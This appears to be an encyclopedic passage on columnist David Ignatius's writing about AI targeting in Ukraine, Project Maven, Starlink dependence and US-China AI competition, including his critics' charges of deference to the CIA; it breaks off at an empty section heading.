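# David Ignatius on AI, war, spying and competition with China

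## Ignatius's career, sources and spy novels

David Ignatius (born 1950) is an American journalist and novelist who writes a foreign-affairs column for The Washington Post, usually about diplomacy, wars and intelligence agencies. Since about 2018 he has also written repeatedly about how artificial intelligence is used to find battlefield targets, how it affects spying, and whether the United States and China could agree to limit it.

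A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on vast amounts of text. It can write, answer questions and reason in words. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, and most current agents are built on a large language model. Much military AI is older and narrower than either, such as a program that picks out a tank in a satellite photograph.

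Ignatius came to these subjects from the CIA beat. He spent ten years at The Wall Street Journal, where he covered the steel industry in Pittsburgh, then the Justice Department, the CIA and the Senate. He was the paper's Middle East correspondent from 1980 to 1983. He joined the Post in 1986 as editor of its Sunday Outlook section, and later ran its foreign and then its business coverage. Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *David Ignatius*, and the profile on the interviewer Charlie Rose's website date his column from 1998; other accounts give 1999. He already knew official Washington through his father, Paul Ignatius, who had been Secretary of the Navy and then president of the Post.

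Ignatius still writes for the Washington Post. RealClearPolitics' *Ukraine, Russia and the Need for De-Escalation* (2026) links to a Post column under his name dated 19 November 2026. He has stayed even though several of the paper's best-known opinion writers left after its owner, Jeff Bezos, remade the section. Jonathan Capehart was one of them, as TheWrap reported in *Jonathan Capehart Becomes Latest Washington Post Writer to Exit After Bezos Revamp*.

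### How he reports

Ignatius relies on interviews and travel. According to the Charlie Rose profile, he talks to "the people who don't talk to the press", a habit that goes back to Beirut. In *WPost's Ignatius Defends CIA Crimes* (2009), the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman identifies Robert Ames, a senior officer in the agency's clandestine service, as one of Ignatius's sources in the early 1980s. Ames died in the 1983 bombing of the American embassy in Beirut. Ignatius told Indiana Public Media that grieving Arabs came to confide in him afterwards because nobody else still living in the city knew the real story. According to Goodman, who misstates the title, Ignatius's first novel, *Agents of Innocence* (1987), used material from Ames. The CIA's website at one point described the book as "a novel but not fiction".

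For his technology columns, Ignatius interviews company founders and executives as well as officials and officers. This lets him learn about things before other reporters do. It also means that much of what he knows about AI comes from people who build, sell or buy it, and he is fairly open about this. In Washington AI Network's *Ep. 18*, a podcast recorded before an audience on 7 May 2024, he described asking the designers of advanced AI systems whether large language models would keep learning at the pace of the previous few years. He said their usual answer was "I don't know." He discounted his own surprise at the speed so far ("what do I know?") but said it had surprised the experts too.

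That interview opened the first AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a Washington event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, through which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt promotes American strength in AI and related technologies. The host, Tammy Haddad, put attendance at 13,000. Ignatius began by thanking her, said he knew nobody who took national-security technology more seriously than Schmidt, and called the invitation an honor. Everyone in the room received a copy of his new novel, and at the end Haddad had the audience hold up the books for a photograph.

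Schmidt campaigns in the debates that Ignatius covers, and Ignatius mentioned one of Schmidt's causes, bringing technically gifted people into government, with evident approval. Readers of the AI columns should know that Ignatius is on friendly terms with some of the people who appear in them. None of this was hidden, though, and compliments to a host are weak evidence about what a columnist will print.

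### The charge of deference

Goodman has raised a harsher version of this worry, about the CIA, since at least 2009. In July of that year, Attorney General Eric Holder was considering appointing a prosecutor to investigate the agency's interrogations of al-Qaeda prisoners, and Ignatius objected in a column. Small Wars Journal's *Kicking The CIA (Again)* (2009) reproduces the opening, in which he imagines foreigners watching the United States "lacerate its intelligence service" and concluding that Americans are "just plain nuts". According to Goodman, Ignatius went on to argue that the Justice Department had already looked at the evidence and declined to prosecute, and that a new inquiry would ruin careers and scare officers away from counterterrorism.

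Goodman answered that the Justice Department of the Bush years had been part of the problem, that interrogators had gone well beyond even the dubious legal authority they had, and that most CIA employees want the law enforced. He wrote that Ignatius thought otherwise because, since Ames's death, he had relied on a circle of clandestine officers who fed him one small side of the story. Goodman has a side too, since he was an analyst, and the agency's analysts and clandestine officers are separate groups with their own loyalties. He also gives no evidence of who the sources other than Ames were. Still, the column as he quotes it does rely on the views of clandestine officers in a dispute over whether to investigate such officers.

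Glenn Greenwald, a lawyer turned journalist, made a broader argument in Salon (2009). Ignatius had written that Barack Obama's reluctance to investigate the Bush years would disappoint "liberal score-settlers". Greenwald took the phrase as proof that Ignatius spoke for Washington's conventional wisdom, and gave two reasons why such journalists resist prosecutions: many had supported the policies, so by excusing the officials they excused themselves, and their access, prominence and income depended on the standing of the establishment they belonged to. Two months later, in a piece carried by Common Dreams (2009), he listed Ignatius among journalists who were "subservient appendages" of political power. Greenwald's claim about motive is hard to disprove, because it fits any columnist who opposed prosecution, whatever his reasons.

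Goodman continued his criticism in CounterPunch (2017), calling Ignatius the CIA's "apologist-in-chief" for a favorable review of Donald Trump's speech at the agency's memorial wall. His most recent criticism, CounterPunch's *The Washington Post’s David Ignatius Remains the Leading Apologist for the CIA* (2025), is easier to check than the others because it concerns a published document, the annual assessment of threats to the United States. Ignatius had judged that the analysts gave priority to Trump's concerns without, as far as he could tell, "fudging the facts", and that the underlying analysis of Russia matched the previous year's. Goodman compared the two assessments and found that the 2024 one described Russia as a "resilient and capable adversary", while the 2025 one called it a "potential threat" to American power and interests. Climate change, which Goodman says had led the list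 of threats for several years, was absent from the 2025 assessment.

Goodman has a point about the wording. The two men disagree about whether softer wording means that the analysts changed their judgment, and the quotations don't show who is right. Goodman didn't have inside knowledge either. He wrote that he would "guess (and hope)" that some analysts were pushing back.

The larger problem for the critics is how often Ignatius has attacked the CIA. Before the 2008 election he suggested that the next president consider whether to "blow up the CIA and start over", and complained that the technology revolution had not prospered under its management. Max Boot quoted the passage in Commentary and found it significant because Ignatius generally defended the agency. In 2012 Ignatius wrote that paramilitary work under David Petraeus, the director who had just resigned, was "swallowing alive" intelligence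 gathering. The National Interest's *Putting the I Back in CIA* (2012) quoted the line with approval.

He was even more critical of drones. In a column quoted in American Security Project's *David Ignatius on Killing vs. Capturing Terrorists*, he called it disturbing that the United States now found it easier, politically and legally, to kill suspected terrorists than to capture them. In "Drones: A Weapon That Needs a Holster" (8 March 2013), reprinted by Harvard's Belfer Center, he called drones an "almost addictive" way of using lethal force without risking American lives, and asked for clear rules. He returned to the subject so often that a supporter of targeted killing complained about his "long series of columns" on it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Three Quick Comments on David Ignatius’ Critique of Drones*.

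So it is wrong to say that Ignatius excuses whatever the CIA does. Goodman's point about his sources is better supported. In the 2013 drone column, Ignatius judged the agency by the moral standard that it should never do anything in the field that would shock the nation's conscience once it became public. He got that standard from a CIA veteran, who had got it from a senior official of the 1980s.

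Iraq is the mistake he has owned up to, and it took him a while. He supported the 2003 invasion. Interviewed in 2004 by the public-radio program On the Media, he said that removing Saddam Hussein had been morally right and that he did not apologize for thinking so. What he regretted was that he and his profession had not looked harder at what would come afterwards. He blamed this partly on a rule of the trade, that a reporter waits for some senator to raise a problem before writing about it. By 20 March 2013, in The Washington Post's *The Painful Lessons of Iraq*, he was calling the invasion one of the biggest strategic errors in modern American history, and he told readers he owed them an apology for being wrong on the main question. (Even there the CIA comes out rather well, as the people who understood that Iraq's army and civil service should stay in place.)

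None of these essays by Goodman and Greenwald discusses Ignatius's writing on AI. The closest is CounterPunch's *How the Washington Post Accommodates Disinformation* (2020), in which Goodman objected to a Post event on deepfakes that paired Ignatius with John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA. Goodman complained that McLaughlin had helped produce the false case for the Iraq war. He did not discuss Ignatius's opinions on deepfakes.

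If the charge applies to the AI columns, it is because of their sources. The data company Palantir features prominently in the 2022 reports from Ukraine, some of the writing on limits draws on a forum with Henry Kissinger, and the 2025 report on spying draws on former CIA officers. A fair test for the columns is Ignatius's own statement in 2004 that on matters of war he wanted to be as skeptical as he could about problems "around the corner".

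### Technology in the novels

Ignatius has published twelve novels, and the last three center on technology. At an Aspen Institute event about *The Quantum Spy* (2017), he said that fiction lets him research subjects that interest him as a journalist without having to reach a "prescriptive judgment about complicated issues". The plots are therefore better read as evidence of what worried him when he wrote them than as forecasts.

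*The Quantum Spy* is about a race between the United States and China to build a quantum computer. Ordinary computers store information in bits, which are either 0 or 1, while quantum computers use qubits, which can hold a combination of both. By manipulating many qubits together, a quantum computer can finish certain calculations in far fewer steps. One of these is factoring very large numbers, which would break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and government messages. The known methods mainly threaten public-key systems, which let strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key, so the Aspen Institute's account exaggerates in describing the machine as "breaking any encryption". The plot also raises questions about ethnic identity and loyalty, and the arrest of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer accused of spying for China, soon put the same questions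 in the news.

Hugendubel's *Praise for David Ignatius*, a bookseller's page, carries endorsements of the book from Michael Hayden and Petraeus, both former directors of the CIA. Ignatius had found serious defects in the agency under Petraeus in 2012, but the criticism evidently did not end their friendship.

At the 2024 expo, a member of the Washington AI Network audience asked whether quantum computing and AI posed problems that could be solved together. Ignatius treated them as separate. He said quantum computing is first of all a hardware problem, because engineers have to keep qubits stable for enough milliseconds to compute something before they "decohere", or lose their quantum properties. Large language models were "rolling along" regardless. A working quantum computer might make them faster and more powerful, but he did not expect it to change them fundamentally. His description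 of the two fields is sound, since large language models run on conventional chips and don't need quantum computers.

*The Paladin* (2020) is about fabricated news. Michael Dunne, a CIA officer, goes to prison after his boss in the agency's science and technology division sets him up. After his release, he hunts for the people who betrayed him. Some of the conspirators call themselves "bandits" and sincerely want to bring down a corrupt world order, while others are colder and want money and power. John Wilson, who reviewed the book in First Things' *The State of Fictional Espionage*, thought it gave new urgency to the worn-out phrase "fake news." He also noticed that, as in earlier novels, spies and investors both look to AI for an edge.

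Four years later, Ignatius discussed the same danger as a newspaperman. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or voice recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said, and at the expo he found it hard to think of a good use for one. He said the Post was spending more and more time on forensics, the examination of files for signs of fakery. He was also glad that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working on provenance, or ways to establish where a picture or voice came from. He gave no details about either. He was vaguer about large language models in journalism, saying they could help reporters and readers open up complicated questions quickly. He then stopped himself, saying that he didn't know what he was talking about and that, if he did, it would be proprietary to the Post.

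In *Phantom Orbit* (2024), the targets are satellites. A Russian named Volkov, embittered by the loss of his son and by the invasion of Ukraine, decides to contact the CIA. According to the *Phantom Orbit* page on David Ignatius's website, his message warns that hidden codes "can make time stop and turn north into south". Navigation satellites broadcast the exact time, and a receiver calculates its position from tiny differences between the signals that reach it, so corrupting the signal would make both the time and the position wrong. Ignatius told the expo that in the book, China in 1995 has no satellites of its own but foresees how much will depend on them and looks for a way into the American supply chain.

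He also cited real cases. One was a Chinese satellite that had apparently retired to the "graveyard" orbit, far from working spacecraft, then started up again and maneuvered back toward orbits where it could intercept others. Another was the war in Ukraine, which he called the first satellite war because Ukrainian forces could not coordinate without Elon Musk's Starlink network and could buy images from many private companies, then use AI tools to identify what was in them.

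Ignatius admired the entrepreneurs who had made all this cheap, but he told Schmidt's audience that depending on them was dangerous. He gave the example of Musk waking up one morning tired of the war, with cars to sell in China, and cutting off access. Ignatius indicated that there was a check against that particular case, which he did not explain, but he still found the example "all too realistic".

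## His 2022 reports on AI targeting in Ukraine

Ignatius had raised the problem of Musk's satellites before the 2024 expo, in a two-part series he reported from Kyiv and a training camp in Britain in December 2022, ten months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The series is about algorithmic warfare, the use of software, including AI, to find targets, match weapons to them and assess the results.

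### The kill chain in Kyiv

In *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, Ignatius described two Ukrainian officers and a technician demonstrating Palantir software on a laptop. Both officers had been computer specialists before the war. Palantir, an American company that started out making counterterrorism tools with the CIA, sells programs that combine data from otherwise separate sources.

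They showed him a kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and checking the damage. It started with a digital map of the front at Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, where the two armies were a few hundred yards apart. Most of the targeting information on the map came from commercial satellites. One click added thermal images, which show the heat from artillery fire. Another brought up a picture, uploaded by a Ukrainian spy, of a Russian tank marked with a "Z", seen through a picket fence. The map is useful mainly because it puts such reports side by side, since a flash of heat doesn't identify the gun that fired and a tank in a spy's picture may drive off within minutes.

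An officer can then open a targeting program and choose a missile, an artillery piece or an armed drone. After the strike, drones check what it hit, and the damage assessment goes back into the system to improve its predictions. Ignatius didn't see these steps. The officers were giving him a demonstration, and he wrote only that in a working operations center they "could" go on to attack.

He used Kherson, the southern city that Ukraine had retaken a month earlier, to show how the system works at full scale. Palantir estimated that about 40 commercial satellites would pass over the area in 24 hours, or one every 36 minutes on average. That is often enough to watch a supply depot but not to follow a truck. A Palantir tool called MetaConstellation let Ukraine and its allies see what commercial data was available for a given area. Palantir normally used fewer than a dozen vendors, but it could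 draw on 306 commercial satellites, with resolution down to 3.3 meters. A tank is about seven meters long, so at that resolution it is too blurry to identify without a finer picture or another sensor. Some satellites carry ordinary cameras, and others carry thermal sensors or synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and so works through cloud.

Soldiers could use a handheld tablet to request more coverage. Starlink, which then had roughly 2,500 satellites in low orbit, carried the data and let units quickly upload intelligence and download targeting information. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told Ignatius that civilians had also sent 453,000 reports through a chat system called eVorog.

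### The larger system outside Ukraine

The laptop in Kyiv ran a limited version with fewer sensors and AI tools, some of them Ukrainian, partly because of restrictions on classified information. NATO partners ran a bigger system on the same Palantir platform from a command post outside the country. They could add secret intelligence to the commercial images, work out where Russian units were, and send the locations to Ukrainian commanders. When Ukraine hit a Russian command post or supply depot, Ignatius thought it a "near certainty" that the location had come this way.

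Ignatius's account of the larger system depended on what people told him. In May 2024 he told the Washington AI Network audience that there was a targeting phase "that I don't know much about because it's pretty secret".

Later reporting supports Ignatius's main point and clarifies the American role. A New York Times investigation, summarized by Deccan Herald, found that the United States had sent precise targeting information to Ukrainian soldiers, and identified a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany, as the hub. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine 70 potential targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). The Americans called the targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves.

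### How the Pentagon came by these tools

In *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk*, Ignatius traced the American side of the story to 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to have AI search sensor data for targets. The AI was meant to recognize, for example, a Russian T-72 tank in drone video, much as facial recognition picks out a face. Google was the leading contractor, but in 2018 its engineers protested so angrily about writing targeting algorithms that, in his account, the company had to withdraw.

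That same year the Army began working with Palantir and other companies on Army Vantage, a database that shows which units are ready to fight and what skills and ammunition they have. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, was frustrated that the old records were spread across too many systems. The Army also began testing algorithmic warfare with the 82nd Airborne Division, which Christopher Donahue commanded in 2020. By the time of the Russian invasion, Donahue led the 18th Airborne Corps, which moved its forward headquarters to Wiesbaden. Ignatius reported the move without saying that the command post was there.

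By 2022 Maven was replacing its detection models every month. Companies competed to build the most accurate ones, and the government picked a new set each month. Ignatius called this a revolution for a Pentagon that usually buys weapons with a 30-year life. A practical reason for the hurry is that such models do badly in unfamiliar places. The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

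His history is broadly right, but events went less smoothly than he suggests. Google declined to renew its contract rather than breaking it, and Kraus notes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it.

Ignatius also wrote that the Army had "these tools in hand" when Russia invaded. It did, but they worked poorly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in the first weeks the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. Ignatius's example of a well-tuned model was one that could spot a T-72 tank under snowy fir trees. Even long afterwards, according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven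 produced ten false detections for every square kilometer it assessed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) nonetheless counts the work of Maven and the corps among the Pentagon's successes with commercial technology, and the speed of the retraining is a fair argument for that view.

### Whether software tipped the balance

Ignatius concluded that with these systems behind brave troops, "the Russians probably cannot win this war". He also made an argument about deterrence, that China should "think twice" about attacking Taiwan. Both conclusions depend on will as well as technology. He wrote that the Afghan army had cracked because it lacked the motivation to fight, whereas Ukraine and the Syrian Kurds who beat the Islamic State had both the weapons and the will.

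Ignatius disclosed that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had approved the demonstration he was shown. Karp also made the most extravagant claim in the series, that having such systems "equates to having tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". Ignatius introduced this with the verb "explains" and did not question it. To his credit, he also reported complaints that government agencies had used Palantir's software to violate privacy and track undocumented immigrants, but he quoted nobody who doubted that the software worked as well as Palantir thought.

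Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, point out that there is little independent verification of Palantir's claim to drive most of Ukraine's targeting, and that defense-technology firms use the war to advertise their products as "battle-tested". Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, call targeting an adjunct in Ukraine, unlikely by itself to defeat an army that relies on mass, and ask why it hasn't already made Russia's defenses collapse. The same question applies to Karp's comparison of AI targeting to tactical nuclear weapons, since an army with those weapons could break through a conventional front in a day, and nothing of the kind has happened.

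The clearest evidence of what the software achieves is about labor, though it comes from exercises. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform that Palantir built for Project Maven and quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

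Using fewer people to find targets doesn't necessarily help an army gain ground. Kherson is a favorable example for the targeting network because the Russian troops there had a wide river behind them and few bridges for their supplies. Ukraine had also recently received American rocket launchers that could hit the targets the network found. When Ukraine attacked again in the summer of 2023, with the same kind of help, it failed to break through Russian minefields and trenches.

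Still, Ignatius's forecast about Russia has held up so far. Cole's *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (2026) reported that the front barely moved between May and November 2026, and that Russia lost more territory than it gained in September and October. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), from the military analyst's newsletter Jomini of the West, counted a small net Russian loss in the last week of November, the sixth in a row. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reported that Russia's autumn push in the Donbas had not broken through either. Ukraine hasn't won, and Moscow still demands the parts of the Donbas that Russia has failed to capture.

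His reasons have held up less well than his forecast. In 2022 he wrote that the Russians had tried to build their own electronic battlefield tools with little success. By April 2024 Ignatius (2024) was reporting, in *How Ukraine's Tech Army Is Taking the Fight To Russia*, that Russia, after a slow start, was "nearly as adept at innovation as Ukraine". He made that trip with a team from Palantir too. A few weeks later, Radio Free's *Washington Post’s David Ignatius Declares Victory in Ukraine…Once Again!* (2024) accused him of having regularly predicted a Ukrainian victory for two years. The accusation is half right about the 2022 series. Saying that Russia "probably cannot win" is a weaker claim than promising that Ukraine will, but he also wrote that David was beating Goliath.

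The lesson for Taiwan is harder to check, because there could be many reasons an attack hasn't happened. Manson gives some reasons to doubt that Ukraine's methods would transfer well. For instance, drones that trail a cable to avoid jamming would not be much use from a ship. The United States therefore wants drones that can find and attack ships on their own, but she reports that automatic target recognition has not yet worked well on them.

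In August 2023 the Pentagon began the Replicator initiative, its main attempt to field autonomous systems in bulk, aiming to have thousands by mid-2025. According to Hvylya's summary of a Foreign Affairs essay by David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, it delivered only hundreds, without a worked-out idea of how to fight with them. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks, the former deputy defense secretary, and Sherman, her speechwriter, draws lessons for reform from the program. The satellites in Ignatius's argument would be useful over the Taiwan Strait, but the United States has struggled to build the weapons to go with them.

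### Dependence on Musk and other suppliers

Ignatius asked in 2022 how far countries should depend on entrepreneurs whose policy views could change. His example, which he also used at the expo, was Musk, who had briefly threatened that fall to cut off access to his satellites.

In late September 2022, Musk ordered a SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, three people told Reuters, whose report Insurance Journal (2025) carried. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* recounts that drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to find their targets, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. Ukraine later took Beryslav and Kherson anyway. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, according to dev.ua's *Musk ordered hundreds of Ukrainian military Starlink terminals to be turned off*. If the report is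 right, Ignatius illustrated Starlink's power with a campaign in which Musk had switched part of it off. Ignatius is unlikely to have known this, since the order stayed secret for almost three years.

He also wrote that the Russians could not connect to Starlink, which later stopped being true. Russian troops began using terminals that middlemen had imported through third countries, and by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to drones that could strike 80 kilometers behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, and Russian units' communications got worse, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute.

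So Musk's control of the network has both helped and hurt Ukraine, and he still has that control. He does not let Ukraine use Starlink inside Russia. Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) report in *Moscow views SpaceX’s Starlink as a grave threat* that President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Donald Trump in July 2026 to help get Musk's permission to use Starlink to guide strikes there, and that Trump made no commitment. Ukraine has had more success in reducing its dependence on foreign software. Bienvenue and colleagues note that most of its military now uses Delta, a Ukrainian-made battlefield map that Fedorov mentioned to Ignatius in 2022.

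The United States had its own dispute with a supplier in 2026. Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, provided the language functions of the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

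The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that talks went on until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his decision in late February. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, and the results were mixed at the time CSIS described the case. By then SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply classified networks.

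This differs from the Starlink case because Anthropic refused new terms and the government ended the relationship; Anthropic did not cut off a service during a battle. Ignatius worried both that companies might withhold their tools from a democracy at war and that authoritarian movements might gain control of democratic societies and use the same tools on their citizens. These concerns conflict when a company refuses to permit domestic surveillance, since the refusal can look like both a danger to the democracy and a safeguard for its citizens. Ignatius hoped that chief executives would share the democratic values of Western governments, but that would not resolve a disagreement about what those values require.

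### Speed and human control

Ignatius also feared that algorithms might eventually take control, "making decisions for reasons they can't explain, at speeds that humans can't match". Henry Kissinger had much the same fear. Ignatius answered in 2022 that human judgment would become more important, but he did not explain how armies should protect it. In the system he saw, a person still chose the target and the weapon.

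The drones Ignatius wrote about in 2024 show one way the decision to strike could pass from people to machines. Each side had nearly 3,000 in the air on any given day, and jammers all along the front blocked GPS and other signals. A Palantir engineer showed him software that plots a drone's route around jammers and air defenses. Half a dozen companies in Ukraine were perfecting AI that would let a drone reach its target through the jamming. An operator who has lost contact with a drone can't call it off, so better jamming strengthens the case for letting the drone decide. Ignatius called the danger of escalation and of the weapons spreading around the world "huge", and quoted campaigners who want new law on autonomous weapons. He also quoted a Ukrainian defense adviser, Giorgi Tskhakaia, who thought such weapons would save lives because drones would fight instead of people.

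Human control can also weaken while a person formally remains in charge. According to Kraus, one officer in Manson's book described agreeing with Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Donahue, whom Ignatius had presented as a pioneer of the system, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

The war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has tested this at much greater speed. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was previously possible. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike that same day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Many people suspected AI, but the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, citing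 The New York Times, reports that military investigators blamed human error because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied old coordinates from when the building was still part of the Iranian base next door.

On that evidence, no algorithm picked the school. But someone has to check that each entry on a target list is still correct, and there is very little time for that at a thousand targets a day.

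## AI competition with China and the case for limits

Four years before he saw Palantir's software in Kyiv, Ignatius already worried that the United States would be too slow to adopt anything like it. Throughout his columns on China, he expresses both that worry and the concern that the two countries need to agree on limits before they lose control of AI weapons. It is hard to act on both, because a government that fears falling behind will not want to accept limits.

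### Aircraft carriers and Sputnik

In *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers* (2018), Ignatius asked whether the Pentagon, which plans shipbuilding 30 years ahead, would still be launching aircraft carriers in 2048, even though they were already "highly vulnerable to attack". The Daily Herald of Everett, Washington, ran the column under that headline on 8 August 2018. The Korea Herald ran what appears to be the same column as "As China's military masters artificial intelligence, why are we still building aircraft carriers".

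He wrote it at the annual meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, which brings together current and former national-security officials and a few journalists. He summed up the meeting by saying that the future of warfare had arrived and that China was "poised to dominate it".

Most of the argument came from Christian Brose, then staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Brose said the United States had a small number of expensive, crewed, hard-to-replace weapons, which he called "exquisite" and which Dwight Eisenhower would have recognized. He wanted large numbers of cheap, uncrewed, autonomous weapons that the military could accept losing. An enemy would do far less damage by shooting down one cheap drone than by sinking one of the Navy's eleven carriers.

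Brose blamed the way the Pentagon spends money. He had calculated that only 0.006 percent of the $74 billion in new defense spending first requested for 2019 would go to science and technology. That would be about $4.4 million, so little that the decimal point may be in the wrong place. The National Science Foundation estimated, more plausibly, that 18 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget in 2015 went to basic, applied and advanced research, and 81 percent to major systems. Ignatius also cited a Pentagon office with branches in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin. It had negotiated 60 contracts with startups under Barack Obama but slowed under Donald Trump for lack of funds and bureaucratic support, according to Christopher Kirchhoff, who had helped run it.

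The column has much less evidence about China. Ignatius reported that Chinese companies had won an AI competition for detecting objects two years in a row. Object detection is useful for targeting, but a company's good score doesn't show that China has a working military system, and he named no Chinese weapon that could disable a carrier. He also didn't quote anyone who would defend carriers. The war in Ukraine has since supported Brose's view of the value of cheap drones, and the Replicator program's shortfall supports his complaint about the Pentagon, but neither settles whether carriers are obsolete.

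In the same column, Ignatius also gave the case for caution. He described a "brilliant" paper written for the meeting by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig warned that AI in war would bring new risks of losing control, so designers had to plan for failure from the start. Ignatius agreed that AI-driven weapons would have accidents and unintended consequences. This is a problem for Brose's plan, since a military with thousands of autonomous weapons has many more chances of an accident than one with a few crewed ships. Ignatius described both papers but did not discuss this conflict.

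Three months later, Ignatius returned to the subject in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.* (2018). The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 frightened Americans into spending heavily on science. Ignatius reported that corporate and government leaders thought China's rapid use of AI should have the same effect, and he called the American response so far "frail". Congress had passed a law calling for a national AI commission, but the commission was still only a concept. The Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was to spend $1.75 billion over six years, which critics feared was far too little.

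### What losing would look like

The commission did come into being, with Eric Schmidt as its chairman, and it reported in 2021. Schmidt then paid for a follow-up by a new group that he also chaired. Ignatius wrote about its report in September 2022, in *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*

The report predicted that without government action the United States would probably not close its growing technology gaps with China. In that case, according to one section, China would capture trillions of dollars from the next wave of technologies, and countries that relied on its products, including American allies, would come under its political influence. The American military would lose its technological edge, and China would annex Taiwan and cut off supplies of microelectronics. Schmidt told Ignatius that the recent law subsidizing American chip factories, the Chips and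 Science Act, would not be enough, because "China has a Chips Act every year".

Ignatius was more skeptical here than he had been in Aspen. He wrote that such scenarios might overstate China's advantage, since its growth was slowing, clumsy government intervention had shaken its technology companies, and its population was aging. He also reported objections that public money for AI would subsidize already very profitable companies such as Google, and that Schmidt was promoting his own industry's interests. But he didn't name these critics. Everyone he quoted by name had worked on the report: Schmidt; his adviser Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman; and Henry Kissinger, who wrote the foreword.

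He concluded that it was "hard to say" whether America was really losing, and that the report was valuable as a reminder of how much it would pay if optimism proved wrong. That is an argument for insurance, and it is a reasonable one as far as it goes. People who buy insurance also ask about the premium, though, and Ignatius did not consider whether racing might itself be dangerous. (Three months later, in Kyiv, he was impressed enough by Western software to warn China off attacking Taiwan.)

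It is hard to tell whether the report's warning was right. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead and that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but if he is right, the United States is far from losing. The report predicted defeat only if the government did nothing, though, and the government has since subsidized chip factories at home and restricted chip sales to China, so the American lead could mean either that the warning was a false alarm or that the government heeded it.

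Ignatius now sounds more confident about the United States. *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping* (2026), a hostile essay, quotes his column of 21 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing: "China isn't as strong as it appeared in Beijing, and America isn't as weak." The essay accuses him of clinging to the idea of American primacy while American influence declines, a view nearly opposite to the alarm he was spreading in 2018.

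### Is it a race?

Other writers object to the whole idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the argument about self-interest that Ignatius had mentioned briefly, and describes Schmidt's commission as "stacked with industry insiders". It also traces the appeal of the word "race" to a belief among some people in Washington that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, would gain irreversible dominance. If that is true, there is a finish line, and coming second is a disaster. Otherwise, the two countries are competing as large economies usually do, and either can fall behind and catch up again.

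*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article on the website of the research firm Rhodium Group, makes the related point that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. The report that Ignatius covered in 2022 is a good example. It had a section on what losing looks like, but much of it was about trade, alliances and Taiwan, which depend on much besides AI.

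Robert Wright went further in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), a version of which appeared in Ignatius's newspaper. He called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse".

The doubters are right that the finish line is an assumption. Their point about motives is weaker, because Schmidt could profit from the alarm and still be right about China. Officials act as if there is a race, whether or not that is a good description. Bessent spoke of preserving an American lead in the same week that the Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

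### Kissinger at the cathedral

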